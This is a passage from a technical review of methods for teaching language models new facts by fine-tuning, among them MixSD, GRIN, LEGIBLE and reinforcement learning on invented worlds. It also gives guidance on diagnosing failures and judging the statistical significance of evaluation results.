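Jan and colleagues conclude that tasks which demand understanding make a model learn facts more deeply. A simpler explanation is that the conversion tasks let the model copy. A prompt that asks for an English version of "Odile Brandt est née à Turku" already contains the birthplace, so the model can translate it correctly without storing the fact, and the loss is small from the start. A question leaves the birthplace out, so the model can lower the loss only by learning it. If so, the new fact should appear in the answer and not in the prompt, and reading-comprehension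 exercises that include the source passage would have the same problem as the conversion tasks.

The better forms mainly improved recall. Even after question-and-answer training, the models correctly answered fewer than half as many application questions as direct ones. With 126 questions, each model's score has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so the ranking of the three weaker forms on application questions is unreliable. Larger models recalled more (72% for a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights, against 38% for one with 1.5 billion) but were still much worse at applying the facts than at recalling them. Jan and colleagues did not measure general ability, and their examples give a model no practice at general tasks, so a team that uses this form still needs replay.

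### Worked reasoning about the new facts

A team could also write examples that use each fact as a step in an argument. Zhao and colleagues got their best results on reasoning tests with such examples, though direct recall was somewhat worse. The examples seem to help much less when the model has to answer without writing out its steps. Shi compared plain restatements of a fact with the training data from CaKE, in which a language model writes practice questions that involve reasoning with each new fact. On two-step questions in which the new fact came first, answered without written steps, three models scored 27–34% after CaKE training and 30% after plain restatements.

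CaKE raised the average over all two-step questions by 4 to 7 points, but the whole gain came from questions whose answer was already in the training text. Worked examples are therefore more promising for a model that will write out its steps, and the team should test them with the steps written out.

### Practising on invented facts with reinforcement learning

A model can also learn to combine facts by practising on invented ones. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody needs to write a worked solution. Their main design worked as follows:

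1. A program invents a world of 25 people and writes an encyclopedia-style article about each.
2. It generates questions that take one to nine steps, such as who is the nephew of a friend of the birdwatcher. Thirty-one worlds supplied about 10,000 training questions.
3. The model sees all 25 articles and a question, reasons in writing and marks its final answer.
4. A program compares the names in the answer with the correct list. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely, and the others less likely.

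The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, made relative gains of 56% to 131% on five benchmarks of multi-step questions, mostly built from Wikipedia. The training contained no real facts, so the model must have improved at something other than knowledge. Part of such a gain can come from learning the answer format. When Kabra and colleagues rewarded models only for using the correct answer markers, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 0.02 to 0.43 on HotpotQA, a two-step question benchmark, while the Qwen3 models' scores hardly changed.

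Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions transferred less well than reinforcement learning. Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on generated arithmetic problems with each method. Its HotpotQA score was 0.59 before training, 0.58 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.67 after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-0.6B, the scores were 0.36, 0.40 and 0.48. Supervised fine-tuning had raised both models' accuracy on the arithmetic to 77%, so the weak transfer wasn't due to a failure to learn the task.

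The prompt contained the facts in all these tests, so the training improves the ability that the fact-in-context test measures. A model that already passes that test has less to gain. Kabra and colleagues also did not mix in any general instruction data.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, applied reinforcement learning to facts that a model had to recall. They invented two sets of categories with made-up names and properties, and trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in three stages:

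1. The model learned both sets from 7,140 short documents each. Chaudhry and colleagues mixed in its original instruction and reasoning data to prevent forgetting.
2. It trained on a few worked answers about one set, written by another Gemini model. These recalled relevant facts one at a time, proposed answers and checked them.
3. It practised on 974 prompts about the same set, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

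Some test questions combined two facts from different documents, such as that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, but with invented names. On these questions, the trained model did about as well as a model with all the training documents in its prompt. It did almost as well on the other set of categories, which it had never practised reasoning about. Adding training examples that spelled out the implications of the practised set did not improve its results on the unpractised set.

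This is good evidence of better multi-step use of facts from memory, but the transfer was fairly narrow. The two sets had the same structure, and each question began with a phrase identifying its set, which narrowed the search. The fine-tuned models in the main comparison had also trained with reinforcement learning but answered without written reasoning, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gain. The comparison doesn't show how much a model would gain from writing out its steps without having practiced doing so.

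Reversed questions, such as "Which company does Odile Brandt run?", remained difficult. The trained model could sometimes answer them by proposing candidates and checking each one, but it did much worse than a model with the documents in its prompt.

The method doesn't replace general data, since every fine-tuning run included it. Chaudhry and colleagues didn't vary the amount, so their results don't show how much it contributed. The method also takes more compute than supervised fine-tuning, because the model must generate long answers both in training and in use.

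### MixSD: training on the model's own wording

Another option is to keep the questions and replace the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model imitate text it would rarely have written. *MIXSD* (2026) introduces mixed contextual self-distillation (MixSD), in which the initial model writes the training answers. Bansal and Sanghavi had found that such answers work poorly when the initial model doesn't know the facts, because the answers then contradict them. MixSD avoids this problem by showing the model the fact during part of the writing.

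For the question "Who is the chief executive of Pellworth Pumps?", the procedure is:

1. Prepare two prompts. The plain prompt $x$ contains only the question, and the informed prompt $x^{+}$ also contains the answer, "Odile Brandt".
2. For each new token, choose the informed prompt with probability $1-\alpha$ and the plain prompt with probability $\alpha$.
3. Give the initial model the chosen prompt and everything written so far, take the token it finds most probable, and add it to the answer.
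4. When the answer is complete, check that it is correct. If it isn't, try again up to ten times, then discard the example.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce the finished answer from the plain prompt, with the ordinary loss.

In symbols, the token at position $t$ is

$$y_t \sim \begin{cases} p_0(\cdot\mid x^{+}, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \\ p_0(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \alpha \end{cases}$$

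where $p_0$ gives the initial model's probabilities and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Both prompts share the same unfinished answer. After "The chief executive of Pellworth Pumps", either prompt may well lead to "is". At the next position, the informed prompt leads to "Odile" and the plain one perhaps to "John", which would usually spoil the answer. If the name takes four tokens and $\alpha = 0.3$, all four come from the informed prompt about 24% of the time, so eleven attempts would produce at least one correct answer about 95% of the time.

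The main experiment trained three Qwen3 models on facts about 50 invented entities, comparing MixSD with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and on-policy self-distillation. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) explains that in on-policy methods, the model in training writes a new answer at each step and learns to match the probabilities given by a teacher model, here the initial model with the fact in its prompt. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the answers once, before training begins.

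| Model | Training | Recall | Fact in the prompt | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None (initial model) | 0 | 100 | 56.5 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 99 | 9 | 14.3 |
| | On-policy self-distillation | 99 | 32 | 5.1 |
| | MixSD, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 100 | 75 | 39.9 |
| | MixSD, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 97 | 79 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | None (initial model) | 0 | 84 | 82.6 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 100 | 96 | 43.2 |
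| | On-policy self-distillation | 100 | 92 | 60.6 |
| | MixSD, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 94 | 99 | 74.3 |
| | MixSD, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 89 | 99 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (initial model) | 0 | 98 | 72.2 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 100 | 77 | 46.1 |
| | On-policy self-distillation | 99 | 100 | 61.8 |
| | MixSD, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 99 | 95 | 70.0 |
| | MixSD, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 97 | 98 | 72.4 |

All scores are percentages. The last column averages five benchmarks of mathematics, code and general knowledge. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the largest model recalled 97% of the facts and lost no general ability on average, but it lost 26 points with supervised fine-tuning. The smallest model lost 16 points even with MixSD. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.7 reduced recall to 71–85%.

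MixSD's advantage shrinks in harder conditions. With 175 invented entities, Qwen3-1.7B's general score fell from 56.5 to 20.7 under MixSD and to 0.5 under supervised fine-tuning. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 real questions, one pass of supervised fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B to answer 16.8%, compared with 9.3% for MixSD at $\alpha = 0.5$. However, MixSD left the model with a general score of 70.0, against 30.4 for supervised fine-tuning.

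*MIXSD* attributes the benefit to training on tokens that were more probable under the initial model. For Qwen3-1.7B, tokens with an initial probability below 0.034% made up 33% of the ordinary training answers and 8% of the MixSD answers at $\alpha = 0.3$. The share fell because the MixSD answers were more than four times as long and the number of such tokens rose only slightly, from 818 to 853. For the other two models, the MixSD answers were roughly 7 and 19 times as long. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on longer answers, which would fit the finding by Shi and colleagues that models lose general ability as their answers get shorter.

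After supervised fine-tuning on the larger set of facts, about half of Qwen3-1.7B's errors on the MMLU exam questions named an invented entity from the training data. Nearly all the rest were short answers with little or no reasoning. With MixSD, at least 71% of the errors were ordinary mistakes in an otherwise coherent answer.

MixSD used no general data and, for the 8B model, came close to removing the need for it. Smaller models would still benefit from replay. Nobody seems to have combined MixSD with replay or compared the two in the same experiment. Other work on self-distillation does mix in general examples. In *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026), every method used 9,000 questions about invented facts and 1,533 worked mathematics solutions for training, because short factual answers differ so much from a reasoning model's usual output.

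The extra computation is modest because the initial model writes the answers only once, before training. On-policy self-distillation with eight answers per question takes about eight times as much computation per example as such offline methods. A more recent method may narrow that difference. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) reports better accuracy, less forgetting and greater efficiency than on-policy self-distillation in an experiment on chemistry questions.

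The experiments show a gain in retention. The recall column covers the trained facts, and the "fact in the prompt" test only requires the model to find the relevant statement among about 50 others. Even the experiments that used facts from MQuAKE, a benchmark designed for multi-step questions, measured only recall, retrieval from the prompt and general ability. MixSD's longer answers might help a model write out its reasoning, but a team that needs multi-step use would have to test this.

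### Adding a loss term for the next reasoning step

A loss on the answer doesn't directly train the hidden states that the next reasoning step uses. Dai and colleagues tried to correct this with layer-wise self-distillation, which gave a small gain that Shi could not reproduce. Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, uses a different target. To teach that Odile Brandt was born in Turku, it adds a loss term to the usual one:

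$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h(\text{Odile Brandt's birthplace}) - h_0(\text{Turku})\rVert^2}{\lVert h_0(\text{Turku})\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of the model being trained, taken from a chosen layer at the end of the phrase. The target $h_0$ is the initial model's state when it reads "Turku" in a neutral sentence. A second term keeps the states for other people's birthplaces unchanged.

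On two-step questions in which the new fact came first, three models scored 62–71% without writing out intermediate steps. This was about twice their score after plain fine-tuning and above the 51–54% they scored on the original facts. The method also worked when Llama 3 8B learned 20 facts about invented people at once. The model answered 49% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 17% after plain fine-tuning and 67% when the question named the linking entity.

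This large gain in multi-step use depends on the model already knowing the linking entity. LEGIBLE could help with the river that runs through Odile Brandt's birthplace, but it offers no obvious target for the Turku question, where the link is Odile Brandt herself. The models also kept more unrelated facts than after plain fine-tuning (79–92% against 65–83%). Shi mixed in no general instruction data and did not test instruction following, mathematics or code, so replay is still advisable.

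### GRIN: inserting the correct answer into reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has difficulty teaching new facts, because a model that has never heard of Odile Brandt will almost never name her by chance. All its answers are then wrong, and training has no better answer to reinforce. *From Memorization to Absorption* addresses this with a method called GRIN, which adds a correct answer to each group of attempts. It has three stages:

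1. The initial model turns each sentence of the source documents into questions and answers, then trains on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
2. With a whole document in its prompt, the model writes more varied questions and a correct answer to each. These questions can involve several facts.
3. Without the document, the model writes eight answers to each question. The correct answer joins them as a ninth, and the model trains on the whole group.

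A program scores each answer. A valid format earns 0.5, overlap in wording with the correct answer up to 0.5, and the key word or phrase 1 point. Giving several final answers costs 0.25. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's average, $A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$, and training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = A^{*}\log p_\theta(a^{*}\mid q) + \sum_{i,t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\big)$$

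The first term covers the inserted answer $a^{*}$ to the question $q$, and $A^{*}$ is its advantage. The sum covers the tokens of the model's own answers. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and clipping this ratio limits the size of each update.

Suppose a correct answer scores 2 and a wrong one 0. If all eight attempts are wrong, the group average, including the inserted correct answer, is 0.22. The inserted answer then has an advantage of 1.78 and dominates the update. When four of the eight are right, its advantage falls to 0.89, the same as that of the model's own correct answers. When all eight are right, every advantage is zero and training on that question stops. The important difference from ordinary fine-tuning is that training continues until the model can answer the question, which may require several facts,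 instead of stopping once it can repeat each fact.

The tests used Qwen3-4B and two sets of documents, one with facts the model lacked and one with facts that contradicted its existing knowledge. Single-fact questions test recall. Multi-source questions require two to four facts together, such as a person's nationality and profession, so they test joint recall more than reasoning. Inference questions are closest to multi-step reasoning, such as working out how old a man born in 1962 was when he became a director in 2008. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

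| Method | New facts: single | Multi-source | Inference | Replaced facts: single | Multi-source | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, from memory | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| SELF-TUNING | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 35.1 | 8.3 | 30.5 |
| GRIN, supervised third stage | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 36.4 | 0.9 | 20.8 |
| GRIN, no inserted answer | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 23.0 | 3.7 | 15.8 |
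| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 54.6 | 34.4 | 42.4 |
| Initial model, document in prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 84.1 | 43.1 | 45.4 |

On new facts, GRIN recalled about as much as SELF-TUNING, the supervised method of Zhang and colleagues, but answered more than four times as many inference questions correctly. Training on the same questions with the ordinary loss gave only 9.3% on inference, so the questions alone don't explain the gain. Without the inserted answer, the score was almost zero. The supervised methods still scored lower than GRIN when trained for up to 50 passes.

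The gain in multi-step use seems real, but its cause is unclear. GRIN also prompts the model to write out relevant facts before it answers, so some of the improvement may come from the written steps. If recall of each fact were independent, a model that recalls 52.5% of single facts would recall both facts for about 28% of two-fact questions, less than GRIN's 31.7% on inference. The model may have learned some documents much better than others, or it may reach some answers without recalling both facts. *From Memorization to Absorption* doesn't report how well the trained model reasons when the documents are in its prompt. That result would help separate better memory from better reasoning. GRIN's advantage was also much smaller on Llama 3.2 3B, where it scored 38.0% on inference about replaced facts, compared with 33.8% for SELF-TUNING.

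GRIN's training used no general data, and its tests did not cover general ability. It includes a strong penalty for drifting from a reference model, but only on questions about the documents, and Shi and colleagues found that a similar penalty on fact answers prevented little forgetting. The model must also write eight answers to every question throughout the third stage. This is practical for a model with 4 billion weights, but the paper warns that for the largest models the computation could approach that of full retraining. A team that tries GRIN should include general examples in the supervised stage and apply the *InstructReplay* penalty to general prompts during reinforcement learning, although nobody appears to have tested that combination.

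## Telling from the test results what went wrong

Rewriting the fact examples or changing the training objective won't help a model that never learned the facts, and more general data won't help one that still reasons as well as it did before fine-tuning. Scores for recall, multi-step use, the fact-in-context test and general ability, all from the same run, usually distinguish these cases. This method is inferred from separate experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it on runs with a known fault.

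### Taking the four scores

1. Run all the tests on the initial model. Its recall and multi-step scores should be near zero, and its other two scores are the reference for later runs.
2. After fine-tuning, ask for each new fact in the wording of the training set and in a new wording.
3. Ask the multi-step questions from memory, then again with the needed facts in the prompt. Require the same kind of answer both times, either immediate or with written steps.
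4. Test general ability on tasks that need a written answer, not only on multiple choice.

In the fact-in-context test, the prompt should contain only the facts the question needs. Feng and colleagues gave models the facts they lacked and asked them multi-step questions. On questions based on Wikipedia, Qwen3-1.7B scored 83.6% when the prompt contained the missing facts for one question and 22.2% when it contained those for 500. Putting the whole fact set into the prompt could therefore make a model with sound reasoning look damaged.

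A low recall score can come from the way the model phrases its answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Knowing but Not Saying*, 2026) fine-tuned models on medical exam questions and tested their general knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B's score on open trivia questions fell from 65% to 44%, while its multiple-choice scores barely changed. They then examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before training but not after. In 77% of them the problem was the format or length of the answer, and adding four examples to the prompt recovered 90%. These were facts from pretraining, so the proportions may differ for new facts. Still, a team should read some of the wrong answers before concluding that the model hasn't learned the facts.

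The rough formula for multi-step accuracy, $M \approx r^k s\,c$, can be turned round to estimate how often the model combines facts that it has:

$$c \approx \frac{M}{r^{k}\,s}$$

If recall $r$ in new wording is 95%, the fact-in-context score $s$ is 80% and accuracy $M$ on questions that need two new facts ($k = 2$) is 14%, then $c$ is about 0.19. Even an undamaged model would not reach 1 when it has to answer immediately. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions, found accuracy of about 60% on questions whose single steps the model had all answered correctly. A value around 0.5 or 0.6 is therefore normal for immediate answers, and 0.19 is low.

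### What each pattern suggests

The percentages in this table are illustrative, not measured. Each multi-step question needs two new facts.

| Pattern | Recall, new wording | Fact in context | Multi-step use | General ability | Likely cause | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, for reference | 2 | 82 | 1 | 65 | | |
| Low recall, general ability intact | 35 | 81 | 6 | 64 | Too little weight on the facts, or too few steps | Make more passes over the facts, or raise their share of the loss |
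| Recall only in the trained wording | 40 (95 in trained wording) | 80 | 8 | 63 | Facts tied to one sentence | Write each fact in more ways |
| High recall, fallen fact-in-context score | 94 | 48 | 24 | 38 | Damaged reasoning | Add general examples, or use better ones |
| High recall, intact fact-in-context score, low multi-step use | 95 | 80 | 14 | 63 | Facts stored but not usable | Change the fact examples or the objective |
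| Only general ability fallen | 94 | 79 | 45 | 41 | General examples that leave out the damaged tasks | Add examples of those tasks |
| Low fact-in-context score before and after | 95 | 35 (initial model 36) | 19 | 64 | Questions that are faulty or too hard for the model | Repair the questions, or train the reasoning skill |
| More multi-step use than recall allows | 40 | 80 | 38 | 64 | Questions the model can answer without combining facts | Rebuild the test |

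Low recall with everything else intact may mean that training stopped too early, because a model learns the form of the answers before it learns the facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts learned the question-answer format within one or two passes. At that point it scored 93% on known facts that were not in the training set. It learned the unknown facts later, and that score then fell by about 15 points, which did not happen when the training set contained only known facts. Extra passes should therefore raise recall, but the team needs to repeat the general tests afterwards and include some facts that the model could already recall before fine-tuning.

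If the model misses many of the training questions, it needs more passes or more weight on the facts. If it answers those but misses the reworded versions, the team should write more wordings of each fact.

If the fact-in-context score falls, training has probably damaged the model's reasoning or its habit of writing out steps. A change in answer length gives an early warning and needs no grading. On general questions that Shi and colleagues' initial models had answered correctly, 24% of answers stayed within 25% of their original length after training on facts alone, compared with 69% after training with *InstructReplay*.

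Adding general text of the wrong kind can make things worse, as Marek and colleagues also found. When Chen and colleagues mixed ordinary Wikipedia passages into the medical training, Llama's trivia score fell further, from 44% to 33%. When they used the same passages only to keep the model's predictions close to those of the initial model, the score rose to 52%. Using such passages as ordinary training text also hurt Qwen2.5-7B, but not a smaller Qwen model.

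The case for "stored but not usable" is strongest when the team has also tested each step separately, as Shi did for facts that replaced old ones. Shi's fine-tuned models recalled 97–100% of the new facts, and the initial models knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the second step, yet accuracy on two-step questions that began with a new fact was about 30%. The wrong answers also help. Models trained in the ordinary way or with CaKE named the linking entity in 25–56% of their wrong answers, for example giving "Japan" when asked for a head of state. If a model answers the Turku question with "Odile Brandt", it has probably found the first fact and gone no further. Another Finnish city would look more like a guess. The team could also let the model write out its steps, which may be enough to make the facts usable without more training.

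When several faults occur together, low recall is usually the one to fix first, because until the model recalls most of the new facts, its multi-step errors come mostly from missing facts.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a model answers 60 of 500 multi-step questions correctly, or 12%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all the questions a team might have asked. The standard error of the score is then

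$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{500}}\approx 0.0145$$

or about 1.5 points. For two models tested on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2.1 points. The scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 4 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is the smallest difference that counts once a team has seen it. To have an 80% chance of seeing one that large, the true improvement has to be about 6 points.

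The number of questions needed to detect a true improvement of $\delta$ with 80% probability is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(v_A+v_B-2\rho\sqrt{v_Av_B}\right),\qquad v=p(1-p)$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances of the two models' scores on a single question, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those scores. With separate sets of questions, $\rho$ is zero, and detecting a rise from 12% to 15% takes about 2,000 questions per model. If both models answer the same questions and $\rho$ is 0.5, about 1,000 are enough.

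Using the same questions helps because some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both. A paired comparison ignores the questions on which the models agree. Let $b$ be the number that only model A gets right and $c_B$ the number that only model B gets right. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c_B-\frac{(b-c_B)^2}{n}}$$

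Suppose models A and B both correctly answer the same 40 of the 500 questions, A alone answers another 20, and B alone answers another 40. A scores 12% and B scores 16%. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the standard error of their difference is 2.2 points, so the 4-point gap is not significant. The paired standard error is 1.5 points, so the same gap is 2.6 standard errors and is significant.

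Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't in tests of new facts. If five questions depend on who runs Pellworth Pumps, a model that has lost that fact will probably fail all five. In the extreme case, 500 questions in groups of five carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the threshold for independent runs rises from 4 points to about 9. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. The remedy is to treat all the questions about a fact as one unit, as Shi and colleagues did when they resampled questions grouped by source. Such problems are often ignored. According to a survey of earlier work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small.

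Even a precise paired test compares only two trained models, while a team choosing a mixing ratio wants to know which recipe is better. The same recipe gives different models when the random seed changes, because the seed sets the order of the examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the added weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The weakest run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had previously attributed smaller score differences to better data.

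Researchers who measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. Their three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found similar variation. Its five seeds gave a variance of 18.2 on one language-understanding task, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, and no seed was consistently better than the others.

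If runs of the same recipe vary by about 2 points, close to what Shi and colleagues saw for forgetting, it takes three seeds per recipe to establish a difference of about 4.5 points and five to establish one of about 3 points. Larger effects need fewer runs. When Shi and colleagues trained *InstructReplay* and its two strongest competitors three times each, *InstructReplay* came out ahead in 35 of 36 comparisons between individual runs.

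Testing many ratios also raises the chance that one looks better by luck. Five loss weights give ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) corrects for the number of comparisons and handles grouped questions. In one of Shi and colleagues' settings, *InstructReplay* led the best competitor by 1.7 points on learning minus forgetting, but the corrected interval ran from −5.2 to 8.4.

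### Tracing low recall to individual examples

When recall is low, a team can check which training examples the model failed to learn. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* by turning each training example into a multiple-choice question and asking the fine-tuned model several times. They count an example as unlearned if the model chooses the right option in fewer than 20% of attempts. Across ten datasets, about 15% of examples were still unlearned after the training loss had settled.

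They trace these examples to five causes and test each by applying a matching remedy. The gains in the table are in percentage points of accuracy. Each range covers four models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, except for the first cause, where it covers four datasets.

| Cause | Share of unlearned examples | Sign of this cause | Remedy and gain | Could a change of ratio help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
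| Missing background knowledge | 18.7% | The initial model fails nearly every attempt | Continued pretraining on background documents: 7.9–8.7 | Unlikely |
| Conflict with existing beliefs | 13.2% | The initial model is confidently wrong | Continued pretraining on correct sources: 1.6–2.8 | Unlikely |
| Contradictory training examples | 14.1% | Similar questions have different answers | Deleting wrong examples and separating incompatible ones: 2.5–2.9 | No |
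| Earlier data forgotten | 17.4% | Accuracy on earlier data falls as training moves on | Shuffling, and repeating data the model is losing: 1.2–1.5 | Yes |
| Too little training | 14.6% | The validation score is still rising when training stops | Adding passes until it stops rising: 1.8–1.9 | Yes |

The listed causes account for only 78% of the unlearned examples. Most of the gains are also small and could partly reflect variation between runs, although they are in the same direction in all four models. The evidence for forgetting is stronger because the gain appeared where forgetting would be expected. On summarisation data, the overlap score with the reference text rose from 0.41 to 0.53 for the first tenth of the training data but barely changed for the last tenth (0.61 to 0.60).

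When the cause is forgotten data or too little training, it helps to change the ratio by giving the neglected fact examples more weight or more repetitions. A team that teaches facts in batches could check recall of earlier batches during training and repeat any that the model starts to forget. Xue and colleagues checked every 500 steps and repeated a dataset if accuracy on it had dropped by 5%. More general instruction data would not directly address any of the five causes. For example, if some of Pellworth's documents still name Odile Brandt's predecessor as chief executive, the team has to correct the documents.

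Their result on missing knowledge seems to contradict the advice to make more passes. On medical questions, extending fine-tuning from 2 to 10 passes raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 8.3 for continued pretraining. Yet Dai and colleagues got almost perfect recall of unknown facts with 50 passes, perhaps because a short fact such as Brandt's birthplace needs little background, while a medical answer often depends on concepts the model lacks. More passes are therefore easier to try first for simple facts, and background documents make more sense when the facts depend on unfamiliar concepts.

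The multiple-choice check can miss recall failures, since Chen and colleagues found that models can often choose answers that they fail to give unprompted. A team should therefore also ask its training questions in open form. The check also covers only single examples, so a model can pass it on a fact and still be unable to use that fact in a multi-step question.

Continued pretraining can also reduce general ability. When Xue and colleagues applied it to another model, OLMo2-7B, scores fell on all six general benchmarks, from 1.2% on reasoning tasks to 8.1% on a multilingual exam. They suggest the losses may be a temporary adjustment to new information, but ordinary forgetting would also lower the scores. Although their standard recipe already contains 80% general text, a team that uses it should still repeat the general-ability and fact-in-context tests afterwards.
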